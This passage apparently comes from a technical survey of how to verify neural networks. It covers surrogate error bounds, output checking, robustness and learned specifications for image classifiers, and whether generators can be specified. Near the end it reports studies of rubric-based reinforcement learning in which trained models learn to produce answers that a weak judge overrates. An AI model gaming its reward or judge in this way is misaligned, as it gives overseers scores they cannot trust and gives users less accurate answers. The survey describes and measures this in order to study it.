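Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, prove stronger bounds of this type for the heat and wave equations, which also cover the error in the gradient. To bound the residual at every point, they divide space and time into cells, evaluate the network at each cell's centre, and bound how much its derivatives can vary within the cell. This is the same grid argument as before, but it uses only the network and the starting data, which are known formulas, so it needs neither L_g nor simulator runs.

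With 250,000 cells, the proven bound on the residual of the one-dimensional heat equation was within 0.2% of the value estimated from the cell centres. For the three-dimensional wave equation, the bound was still 3.6 times as large as the estimate with a billion cells. The final error bounds ranged from about 0.004 for the heat equation to 0.04 for the three-dimensional wave equation, for starting data that peak at 1. Both equations have simple exact solutions for these starting data, so the experiments test the method but don't solve a new problem.

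The algorithm keeps halving the cells until the bound falls below the user's target. It may never stop, even if the network is accurate enough, because the estimate can be larger than the true error. Haugen and colleagues prove that it stops whenever the residual estimate itself is below the target.

Each of their networks represents a single solution. If a surrogate also took the conductivity and the starting temperature as inputs, the bound would have to cover those too, and each added input would increase the number of cells.

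### Checking each answer

If users only need to trust the answers they get, checking each one against a specification can be enough. This output checking proves nothing about the network, but it can still be rigorous, as a small circuit shows.

A 1-ohm resistor is in series with two 2-ohm resistors in parallel, so the total resistance is 2 ohms. With 1 volt applied, an inaccurate solver outputs 0.6 volts across the parallel pair. The power would then be 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²/2 = 0.52 watts. The true voltages minimise the power, so the true power is at most 0.52 watts and the resistance is at least 1/0.52, or about 1.92 ohms. For a current of 1 ampere, the solver outputs a split of 0.6 and 0.4 amperes between the parallel resistors, which gives a power of 1 + 2 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.4² = 2.04 watts. The true currents also minimise the power, so the resistance is at most 2.04 ohms. Although both estimates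 are wrong, together they prove that the resistance is between 1.92 and 2.04 ohms.

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) applies this principle to an electrode that treats heart tissue with electric pulses. A solver supplies a voltage field with the right values at the electrodes and a current that conserves charge exactly. A small independent program checks those requirements and computes an interval for the electrical impedance, using arithmetic that bounds every rounding error. This doesn't require the true solution, and the fields can come from either a conventional solver or a network.

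The most successful networks predicted how to mix 6 or 12 basic patterns taken from the training solutions. Their inputs were the ratio between the conductivities of blood and tissue and, in one version, the electrode's length. The table compares the certified intervals with conformal intervals, which use a statistical error margin set from held-out examples, here with a target of 90% coverage.

| Inputs | Test cases | Width of certified interval | Certified interval correct | Conformal interval correct |
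|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, inside the training range | 6 | at most 0.0021% | 6 | 5 |
| One, outside it | 6 | 0.8% to 15% | 6 | 0 |
| Two, inside the training range | 12 | at most 0.0019% | 12 | 12 |
| Two, outside it | 8 | 0.27% to 25% | 8 | 0 |

Outside the training range, the conformal margins were too narrow every time, because held-out examples from inside the range give no information about errors beyond it. The certified intervals became wide there, so the user can see that the answer is poor.

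A prediction took about a millisecond and the check about a second. FEniCSx, an established simulation package, computed both fields from scratch in 3.8 seconds, so checking every prediction removes most of the network's speed advantage.

The check also identified networks that seemed accurate but weren't. In one test, a neural operator, which predicts the whole field point by point, had a median error of 0.36 millivolts on a 1-volt field. However, its certified intervals were at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance itself, and the impedance computed from its voltages was 98–99% too low. Near the electrode's edges, the grid has cells only a nanometre thick, and an error of 0.1 millivolts across such a cell implies a huge electric field, so a low average voltage error did not ensure an accurate impedance.

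Dovelos tested one problem, and the underlying principle requires a linear equation that doesn't change with time. Output checking also needs a plan for failures. If an interval is too wide, someone has to run the slow solver, which is practical in a design office but may be impossible in a cockpit.

### Small errors that add up

A simulation may call a surrogate thousands of times and feed each output into the next call. Suppose one call is off by at most ε, and one step of the reference multiplies any existing error by at most L. After n steps, the error is at most:

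ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10ε, however long the run. If L is 1, the error can reach nε after n steps. If L is 1.01, the bound after 1,000 steps is about 2 million times ε. The bound holds only while the simulation stays in the domain where ε is a proven bound, and errors can push the simulation out of that domain.

Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, observed both problems in a simulation of a collapsing star. Their network replaced the calculation of how neutrinos interact with matter, and a safeguard sent any case too unlike the training data back to the exact solver. The simulation moved so far from the training data that the exact solver handled about 97% of cases or more, and the combined program ran slightly slower than the original.

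Even with the safeguard, one run that never crashed ended with a density 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps, an average of 0.0033% per step. Random errors of that size would largely cancel and leave a deviation of about 0.26%, but nearly all of these errors were in the same direction. Accuracy on held-out data didn't help to choose a better network either. Across fourteen networks, Thümmler and Kuroda found no relationship between error and survival once they accounted for differences between families of networks. Without that adjustment, higher error seemed to go with longer survival.

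When a network is called repeatedly, it can be better to prove a property of the whole run. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) do this for networks that model how a system moves, using a barrier function, which is a non-negative danger score that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the score starts at 0.01 and its expected value rises by at most 0.0001 per step, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 0.01 + 100 × 0.0001 = 2%. This proves a bound only for the system as the network models it, so applying it to the real system also requires a bound on the network's error.

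Sometimes that bound can only be statistical. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber–Physical Systems Under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) consider systems for which engineers have a simulator but no equations. They learn a surrogate from simulated runs and allow real runs to follow a somewhat different distribution.

### When the reference is wrong

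These proofs show that a network agrees with a program, but the program may be wrong. Dovelos took a correct solver and introduced five plausible one-line errors. As the grid became finer, the answers of all five faulty programs converged, which is the usual sign that a simulation is working. One program's answer was only 0.2% from the true impedance. A network trained on that program would learn its error, and a proof of |f − g| ≤ ε would show only that the network matched the faulty program to within ε. The certificate detected all five errors because it refers to the equation instead of the program.

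The equation may also be wrong about the world. Measurements are needed to establish that a formula describes heart tissue or a wet runway, because a certificate cannot show this. The error bounds from measurement and proof can then be added. If tests show that the reference is within 50 metres of real braking distances, and a proof shows that the network is within 3 metres of the reference, the network is within 53 metres of the real distances wherever both results hold. There is then little point in spending a month to reduce the 3 metres to 1.

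This division of labour suits industries where regulators have already accepted the reference. Ducoffe describes Airbus's reference models as physics models that the authorities have validated, and the open question is whether the surrogate is as safe as they are. The simulator can no longer serve as the specification if developers later retrain the network on real landings because the simulator is inaccurate. The better network will then disagree with the simulator wherever it has corrected one of the simulator's mistakes.

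## Image recognition and substitutes for a missing specification

Image recognition lies between tasks whose answers someone has already written down and open-ended generation. People usually agree on what a picture shows, so they can judge a network's label right or wrong. But no known formula picks out the arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian. Geng, Le and colleagues argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) that writing one would be no easier than programming the recogniser directly. Even the labels are sometimes doubtful. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, includes some that look alike to people but carry different labels.

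Researchers have therefore either proved weaker properties or built something to stand in for the missing formula.

### What local robustness proves

The weaker property is usually local robustness. Let F(x)[i] be the network's score for label i, and suppose that i has the highest score for picture x. The network is ε-robust at x if, for every other label j:

F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] > 0 for all x′ that differ from x by at most ε in each pixel

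If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε is 0.05, all pixels may change at once, each independently becoming lighter or darker by up to a twentieth of the range.

Such faint changes matter because their effects add up. Suppose one label's lead over another is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST picture, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction reduces the lead lowers it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.96. That is enough to flip the label if the lead was 1.9, but not if it was 2. An altered picture that flips the label is an adversarial example, and a robustness proof guarantees that none exists within ε of x.

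The proof shows that the network labels pictures near x consistently, but not that the label is correct. A network can be robust around a 7 that it misreads as a 1, and it then misreads all the neighbouring pictures too. Requiring i to be the true label rules out this error, but only near x. A network that gives every image the same label is robust everywhere, and it still passes the stricter test on every picture that has that label.

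The regions are also too small to cover new pictures. Geng and colleagues found that even the closest two MNIST pictures of the same digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. They report that regions around the training pictures cover 0% of the test pictures. They call this approach "data as specification" and object that it overfits, because the specification covers almost nothing beyond its reference points.

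A better verifier wouldn't help much. In one example, the training picture closest to a test picture of a 1 has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, which the network classifies as an 8. The test picture is further away than that, so no robust region around the training picture can include it.

The distance measure limits how robust any network can be. A uniformly grey picture lies within 0.5 of every possible picture, so no network can be robust at ε = 0.5 around both a 1 and a 7. But sliding a digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which puts two nearly identical pictures at a distance of 1, the maximum.

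### Patterns of active units

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) restate the requirements paradox as a "chicken-egg problem" and conclude that an algorithm should learn the specification as well.

Their candidate is a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Pictures of the same digit tend to activate similar units even when their pixels differ a lot. To find the pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues run the network on every training picture of a 1 and count how often each unit is active. With a threshold δ of 0.99, the pattern requires a unit to be active if it was active for at least 99% of those pictures, and inactive if it was active for at most 1%. All other units can be either active or inactive.

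A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the label 1 to every input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any known picture. The pattern makes the proof easier, since a unit with a fixed state needs no case split. For a network with 256 units per layer, the verifier Marabou completed the proof for the digit 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 ones in the test set, or 84%.

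The choice of δ involves a trade-off. Adding up the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the ten digits produces these totals for the 10,000 test pictures:

| Threshold δ | Pictures that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of a picture following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold adds units to the pattern, so fewer pictures follow it. At a threshold of 1.00, the patterns were so loose that Geng and colleagues could take any two and construct inputs that followed both. At 0.99, they proved that no input follows two patterns at once. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a threshold of 1.00 gave no pattern.

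The main weakness is that the specification comes from the network it is used to test, so it fails the first of the four conditions for a meaningful proof, which is independence. The training labels provide some outside check, because a network that read ones as sevens would fail. But nobody has checked that the other inputs in the verified region look like ones. If a picture of a lamp post activates the same units, it belongs to the region, and 1 counts as its correct label in the proof.

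Patterns can also make a failing network pass. Geng and colleagues took seven pictures with known adversarial examples and required robustness only for neighbours that also followed the digit's pattern. With δ at 0.99, all seven cases passed at ε = 0.05, and six still passed at ε = 0.3. The networks hadn't changed and the adversarial examples still existed, but the new property excluded them. For real protection, a system would have to reject every input that follows no pattern, and by the figures in the table, that would include more than a fifth of the genuine test digits.

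In their later work, Geng and colleagues look for the smallest pattern that still allows a proof. One method drops a unit from the pattern, runs the verifier to check whether the proof still holds, and puts the unit back if it doesn't. They illustrate the gain on the aircraft collision networks, using a region of head-on encounters where the advice is "weak left". Small neighbourhoods around three reference points cover 4.2% of this region. A pattern learned from the whole region covers 26.4%, and a reduced version covers 32.4%. For VGG-19, a large image network, they could estimate patterns but not verify them.

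### Proofs about scenes

Another substitute describes the scene instead of the pixels. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, studied a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker, using a picture from the car's front camera. Two numbers describe each scene: the distance d in metres and the angle θ between the car and the marker. They trained a second network, the decoder G, to turn these numbers into a picture. If P is the network that estimates the distance, the property is:

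|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 for every d and θ in a given range

The correct answer, d, is one of the inputs, so nobody has to define a lane marker in pixels. Unlike local robustness, this property requires correct estimates. A network that always estimated the same distance could satisfy it only within a strip half a metre wide. The verifier's search is also easier because it covers two numbers instead of 256 pixels.

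*CAMUS* proposed using a simulator to define the pictures, but the code that draws them is too complicated for most verifiers. Serrano and colleagues replaced it with a simpler decoder, trained on 10,000 simulated pictures that were cropped, turned into black and white, and shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They divided the scenes into 400 cells, each covering about 13 centimetres and a hundredth of a radian. After 208 hours, they had proofs for 218 cells, counterexamples in 56, and no answer for 126.

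Each counterexample is a scene that an engineer can understand. For example, failures occurred when the car was nearly 3 metres from the marker and at a positive angle to it. Developers can collect more pictures of such scenes, whereas a counterexample made of pixel noise gives them little guidance.

However, Serrano and colleagues say the proof holds only "modulo the learned decoder". Real roads have shadows, rain and other cars, which two numbers can't describe. In a second experiment, the pictures had random gaps in the marker, and the decoder learned an extra input to represent them. Using a modified network and a looser tolerance, they verified 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. They also trained the decoder and the distance estimator on the same pictures, so the same kinds of scene may be missing from both.

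Local robustness could help extend the guarantee from the decoder to the simulator. The guarantee would carry over if every pixel of the decoder's picture were within η of the simulator's picture for the same scene, and P gave a good estimate for all pictures within η of the decoder's. But someone would have to bound η over the whole range of scenes, as with the surrogates in the previous section. This decoder may not be accurate enough, since its pictures scored 0.823 on a similarity index where 1 means identical.

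### A second network that recognises the concept

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let one network define the concept for another. Suppose f steers a car and g is a specialist trained only to recognise stop signs. The requirement to slow down at stop signs becomes:

g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can treat f and g as one larger network with a shared input, so Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to Marabou. A car that always slows down also satisfies this rule, so a second rule would have to define when the car should keep going.

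The same method can define the input domain. An autoencoder is a network that compresses and rebuilds a picture, usually badly if the picture is unfamiliar. Xie and colleagues required a network to be confident in its label whenever the autoencoder's version was close to the original. The counterexamples they showed looked much more like digits than those found without this condition, which often looked like random noise.

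Researchers ran 2,200 checks on small networks, half with MNIST and half with German traffic signs. The checks covered three properties: agreement with a specialist, confidence on familiar pictures, and agreement between two complete classifiers. On MNIST, one check ran out of time and every other check produced a counterexample. On the traffic signs, the classifiers passed every check for agreement with the specialist and failed every check for the other two properties.

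The traffic-sign proofs are surprising because they cover every possible input, including noise, and one would expect two separately trained networks to disagree on some of it. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the pictures explains the result. Another possible explanation, which should be ruled out, is that the specialists never output "yes". A network trained to detect one sign among many can be right most of the time by always outputting "no", and the property would then hold trivially. Finding, for each specialist, one input that makes it output "yes" would rule this out.

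A counterexample is also harder to interpret here than with the collision table. It shows that the two networks disagree, but a person has to look at the picture to decide which is wrong. If the picture is noise, there may be no right answer.

### Rules mined from older programs and data

Many networks inside computer systems also lack a specification, even though their inputs are a few meaningful numbers. Pensieve, for example, picks one of six bit rates, between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second, for the next four seconds of a streamed video. A higher rate looks better, but the video stops if the next piece arrives too late. Which rate is correct in a given situation is hard to say, but engineers have for years used hand-written algorithms to choose one.

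*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SpecTRA, a program that derives rules from the behaviour of such algorithms. For Pensieve, it uses records of two older algorithms. It divides the possible situations into small boxes and keeps those in which neither algorithm chose certain bit rates. It then merges nearby boxes into larger ones. One resulting rule is that Pensieve should use one of the two lowest bit rates if only 4 to 5 seconds of video are waiting to play, the last two pieces each took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds to arrive, and the piece before them took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds.

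SpecTRA produced 30 rules. Chaudhary and colleagues checked three versions of Pensieve against them with α,β-CROWN:

| Version | Rules proved | Rules refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Original | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

No version satisfied all the rules. In test runs, though, they followed the rules in 97–99% of the cases where the rules applied, so the verifier found failures that ordinary use rarely triggers. Some may never occur, because the verifier allowed inputs that a rule doesn't mention to take any combination of values within their observed ranges. Others look like real mistakes. For example, when one piece of video was left and the previous download had been slow, the large version chose the highest rate, while one of the older algorithms chose the lowest.

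A violation isn't necessarily an error, though. One of the two older algorithms breaks the rules in 13% of the cases the rules cover, even though SpecTRA derived them partly from that algorithm's behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the rules as guidance, not strict requirements. A network that always obeyed them might also lose the advantage that led engineers to replace the older algorithms.

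Mining can also produce a bad rule that scores well in tests. SpecTRA produced one for Aurora, a network that adjusts how fast a computer sends data. The rule requires the sending rate to change under every condition in a wide range. Aurora's three versions satisfied it in every covered observation, because the network's output, a decimal change in the rate, is almost never exactly zero. But the output varies continuously, so if it is positive in one situation and negative in another, it must be zero somewhere in between. A network can therefore satisfy the rule only by speeding up throughout the whole range or slowing down throughout it, and a sensible controller would do neither. The verifier ran out of time on all three versions.

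*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) derives rules from labelled examples, without an older algorithm. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the input range in two so that each part contains examples with similar labels. Each final part becomes a rule that sets a range of permitted outputs for a box of inputs. The paper reports improvements of up to 53% over rules written by people, on a score that combines the rules' accuracy with the share of examples they cover.

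AutoSpec also gives each rule a statistical guarantee. With 50,000 examples, an observed accuracy of 97% implies a true accuracy of at least 96.45%, at 95% confidence. But examples outside the rule's box all count as correct, so a rule that applies to 1% of the examples could be wrong about all of them and still have 99% accuracy. The underlying inequality also assumes that the rule was fixed before looking at the examples, but AutoSpec uses the same examples to create the rule and to certify it.

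A decision tree that covers every input is itself a model of the task, so when its output differs from the network's, the network's output may be correct.

### Requests in plain language

Even a user who knows what to ask may be unable to express it in pixels, an example of the embedding gap. In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) let the user write the requirement as a sentence, such as "the network should classify the bird correctly even if its beak is hidden". A language model extracts the object, "beak", and the operation to perform on it. A detector finds the object in a particular photograph and draws a box around it. Another program then writes a local robustness property for the pixels in the box, and an ordinary verifier checks it.

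In the language step, two commercial language models identified the object or the operation correctly in 85–100% of requests, depending on the model, the settings and the data. Finding the object was much harder. On photographs of birds, the best single setting located the right part in 55% of cases. At least one of the four settings succeeded in 83% of cases, but a user would have to look at the boxes to know which one was right. The procedure therefore asks the user to approve the box before the verifier starts.

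Tabular data, such as credit applications, needs no detector because each feature has its own column. The language models identified the column and the change in 98–100% of these requests, so for tables the method mostly saves people the tedious work of translating the requests themselves.

The formula can still differ in meaning from the sentence. For pictures, the language model must choose from nine operations, such as removing an object, adding noise or changing the brightness. None of them is "hide", so a request about a hidden beak has to be expressed with a different operation. The formula also requires the label to stay the same, while the sentence required it to be correct. The bird classifier in the experiments was 74.58% accurate, so for about a quarter of photographs, a successful proof would show that a wrong label stays the same. Each proof also covers only one photograph, not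 beaks in general.

### Whether the specification needs verifying too

Decoders, specialists and object detectors are learned, and nobody has a full specification for them either. To verify the stop-sign specialist g, engineers would need another specification, perhaps another network, which would also need verifying. The same regress can arise for any learned specification, including a network that grades generated text.

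The proof can still be useful if someone has tested the specialist g separately. Suppose tests on real roads show that g misses at most one stop sign in a thousand, and a proof shows that f slows the car whenever g outputs "yes". Then f can ignore a stop sign only if g misses it, so f ignores at most one in a thousand. The uncertainty remains, but an engineer looking for signs that f misses needs to search only the pictures that g gets wrong.

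Testing f directly could establish the same figure. The proof is more useful when f changes often, because each new version needs a new proof but no new road tests. The proof is also more useful when many manufacturers can use the same specialist. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks for this purpose.

The proof can't reveal a mistake that both networks make. If neither has learned to recognise a stop sign covered in snow, g outputs "no", f doesn't slow the car, and the property still holds. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specialist on different data, and preferably giving it a different design. This makes shared mistakes less likely but the proof harder, since f must slow the car for every input that g accepts, including any meaningless ones.

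## Whether text, image and music generation can be given a specification

People usually agree on whether a picture shows a stop sign, even though nobody can write down the rule they use. They agree less about the results of open-ended generation, which means producing text, images or music where many different outputs are acceptable and people judge which ones are.

The case against verifying a generator of this kind rests on three premises:

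1. Formal verification needs a rule that decides whether an output is acceptable.
2. For open-ended requests, acceptability depends on human judgement, and nobody has written that judgement down as a rule.
3. A learned judge that stands in for the rule is another unverified network.

If all three hold, no proof can establish that the generator does its task well. A proof could show only that it meets a partial specification, such as a limit on length.

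### Specifying how often each output appears

The first premise is too strict, because a specification can apply to the distribution of outputs rather than to each output separately. Suppose a network turns a random number u between 0 and 1 into the roll of a die. Any single roll is acceptable, since a fair die can show any face, but we can require each face to come from a sixth of the range of u, give or take 0.001. A verifier can check this by finding the values of u where the output changes from one face to another and measuring the distances between them.

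This works because we know how likely a fair die is to land on each face. Some scientific generators have an equally clear target. For example, for networks that propose arrangements of atoms, a formula from physics determines how much more likely one arrangement is than another.

A text generator also defines a distribution. It computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The matching specification would be:

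½ × Σ |P(y) − T(y)| ≤ ε, summed over all texts y

Here P(y) is the probability that the generator produces y, and T(y) is what that probability should be. But nobody has a formula for T. If T describes what people write, we know it only from samples, the texts people have written.

Samples reveal very little about the distance between two sources when there are so many possible texts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^200 texts of 50 words. Suppose one source picks uniformly from all of them and another picks uniformly from a random half. The sum above gives a distance of 0.5, yet samples can't distinguish the two sources until some text appears twice, which takes about 10^100 draws. Real writing has far more structure than this, and assumptions about that structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions.

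Developers can't calculate the missing distance from the training loss either. On average, the loss equals the unpredictability of human writing plus the generator's mismatch with that writing. Nobody knows exactly how unpredictable human writing is, so if the loss is 3 bits per word, the mismatch could be 0.1 bits or 1 bit.

Matching T might not help the user, because human writing includes careless emails and bad poems, and a model that matched T perfectly would produce them as often as people do.

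### Rules that people have written down

Having many right answers isn't enough to establish the second premise, since a school timetable has many and still has a complete set of rules. Some artistic forms have written rules too. In the simplest kind of species counterpoint, a traditional exercise for music students, the student adds a second melody to a given one, writing one note for each note of the original. The two melodies must always form consonant intervals, begin and end on a unison, fifth or octave, and avoid parallel fifths and octaves. With ten notes and eight choices for each, there are about a billion candidate answers, and a program can check any one of them instantly.

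A textbook's full list of such rules is close to a total specification for a student who needs a correct exercise, but not for a listener. A line that stays a third above the given melody, except at the two ends, is dull even though it breaks none of the rules above. Textbooks often limit runs of thirds for this reason, but each added rule removes only one kind of dullness.

A rule of metre can accept nonsense and reject good verse. Strict iambic pentameter requires ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed. "The man the dog the man the dog the man" meets this rule, but "To be, or not to be, that is the question" breaks it because it has eleven syllables.

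AI companies have tried to write down much broader rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document about how its language models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested it with requests that bring two values into conflict, such as one for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Three language models from different companies each received the full document and decided whether responses complied with it.

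Any two of these evaluators agreed about 70% of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement could be evaluator error, but Zhang and colleagues trace much of it to different readings of the document's principles. They also found cases where two principles contradict each other and no response can satisfy both. They deliberately chose difficult requests, so the document probably settles ordinary requests more often.

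A rubric is a narrower attempt at a specification, a checklist written for a single request. An answer to a medical question, for example, might earn points for stating the dose, listing the side effects and saying when to see a doctor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to score well on such rubrics, with another language model deciding which criteria each answer met. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

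Even with a strong judge, the training had a mixed effect. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This can happen when, for example, a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, none of which measures accuracy. A short, correct answer that meets three criteria scores 0.75, while an answer that meets all four and adds ten false statements scores 1.

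Researchers are trying to write better rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training. But a repaired rubric still covers only one request, while verifying a generator requires a rule for every request in the domain.

One could instead define an acceptable story as one that at least seven of ten named readers approve. This definition is precise, but no one can tell whether a story meets it until the readers have read the story. Verification has to cover every story the generator might write, so it would require a model of the readers' judgments.

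### Putting a learned judge in place of the rule

A learned judge J takes a request and an output and returns a score. If G is the generator, a verifier can try to prove:

J(x, G(x)) ≥ 0.8 for every request x in the domain

The random numbers that G uses count as part of x. Verification tools already handle small cases of this form. In the competition's image-generator task, one network generates an image of the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The property requires the two distances to agree closely.

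What such a proof says about quality depends on the judge's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

If bias and noise together never exceeded 0.1, a proven score of 0.8 would guarantee a true quality of at least 0.7. The same reasoning applies to a surrogate and its simulator, but there one can run the simulator to measure the surrogate's error, whereas the paper treats true quality as unobservable. People can estimate the judge's bias on stories they have read, but those estimates don't bound its bias on stories they haven't.

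Neural networks that judge creative writing are often wrong about what people prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. The best off-the-shelf language model picked the preferred story 73% of the time and networks trained for the task reached 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models are worse at judging texts when the easier clues are removed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares texts that are free of serious errors and similar in length, and keeps only pairs where at least two of three trained annotators agreed on which was better. Fourteen language models picked that text 53.9% of the time on average. The abstract reports 81.8% for models trained to write out their reasoning before judging, but that is the result for the best of three such models, on English texts only. The three models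 together averaged about 65% over English and Chinese.

These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be better. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with people about the originality of research proposals in 43 of 60 comparisons. That is close to the LitBench figure, but 60 comparisons are too few to show whether judges have improved.

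Language models used as judges can be too harsh or too generous. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), only 3 of the 150 plots that were creative by the human standard also counted as creative by language-model ratings. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's scores differed from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity, and the judge favoured machine-written stories without being told who had written them. *SpecEval* (2025) reports a smaller bias of the same kind, with two judges scoring their own outputs slightly higher.

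An error rate measured on one set of texts may also not apply to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an LLM judge of software projects that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

A judge's errors matter more for a generator than for the network that Xie and colleagues checked against a stop-sign specialist. That network's pictures come from the road, whereas a generator produces the texts that its judge scores. If developers train the generator to score well, it can learn to write texts that the judge overrates.

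Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect by asking three stronger models, every 25 training steps, whether the answers really met the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of those criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. In about a third of all these errors, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.

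The three stronger models can be wrong too, though they matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other. A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, supports the finding. The model trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain.

A proof relative to a judge is therefore most useful when the judge detects something narrow that people can test, such as a weapon in a picture, and when nobody has trained the generator against that judge. Whether a story is good is not a narrow, testable property, so a proof about it would mostly describe how the judge behaves rather than how good the story is.

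### How much of each task has a written rule

Generation tasks differ widely in how much of them a rule can decide:

| Request | What a written rule can decide | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a formal contract | Whether the program meets the contract | Whether the contract asks for the right thing |
| Counterpoint exercise | Intervals, movement and endings | Whether the tune is worth hearing |
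| Translation | Fixed terms, names, most numbers | Meaning and tone |
| Summary | Length, whether quotations match the source | Accuracy, and which points matter |
| Story | Length, language, required words | Nearly everything else |

A formal contract defines what a program may assume about its input and what it must produce. Many programs can satisfy the same contract, and all of them are text, so a task can have a total specification even when its output is text and many different outputs are correct. With a contract, a person has written down what counts as success before the generator starts.

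The source text limits what a translation may mean, but it doesn't always determine which words are correct. French has two words for "you", and the choice depends on how well the speakers know each other, which the source may not mention. Even the rule that numbers must stay the same fails when a translator converts miles to kilometres.

A specification for summaries could require that a summary be short and contain only statements from the source, but copying the source's first sentence satisfies both conditions. A stronger specification would need a criterion for which points matter, and that depends on the reader.

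The user's purpose can place a request higher in the table. If someone wants a story only to practise the 500 most common words of a language, checking the story against a list of those words covers most of what they care about.

### Proofs about small transformers

If the missing rule is the obstacle to proof, then proofs should be possible for the type of network that generates text when its task has a rule. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on transformers, the design behind current language models. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, the component that weighs the items in the input and combines them. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of sequences.

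The property was a lower bound on accuracy when all sequences are equally likely. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, sequences, so a computer can run the network on all of them. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs that would still work when the list of numbers is too long to test every sequence. They used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what algorithm a network has learned from its weights.

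The algorithm is simple. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 10, 20, 30, 31, about 77% of the weight goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so 31 gets the highest score.

Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof can skip most sequences. Take 5, 9, 40, 12. The relevant simpler sequences end in 12, contain 40 and use at most one of the other two numbers, like 5, 5, 40, 12 or 9, 40, 9, 12. If the network answers 40 for all of these, it must also answer 40 for the original. So it is enough to check combinations of three numbers, and an even shorter proof checks only combinations of two:

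| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The three-number proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence. Its bound is a few percentage points looser because it assumes the worst order of the numbers and counts a sequence as wrong if any of its simpler versions fails. The two-number proof gives an even looser bound because it adds up worst cases that can't occur together, as plain intervals did in the example with two ReLUs.

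The advantage of a proof over running the model on every sequence grows with the length of the list. For 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2^148 operations, which is about 2^70 times the number used to train GPT-3. The proof for three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

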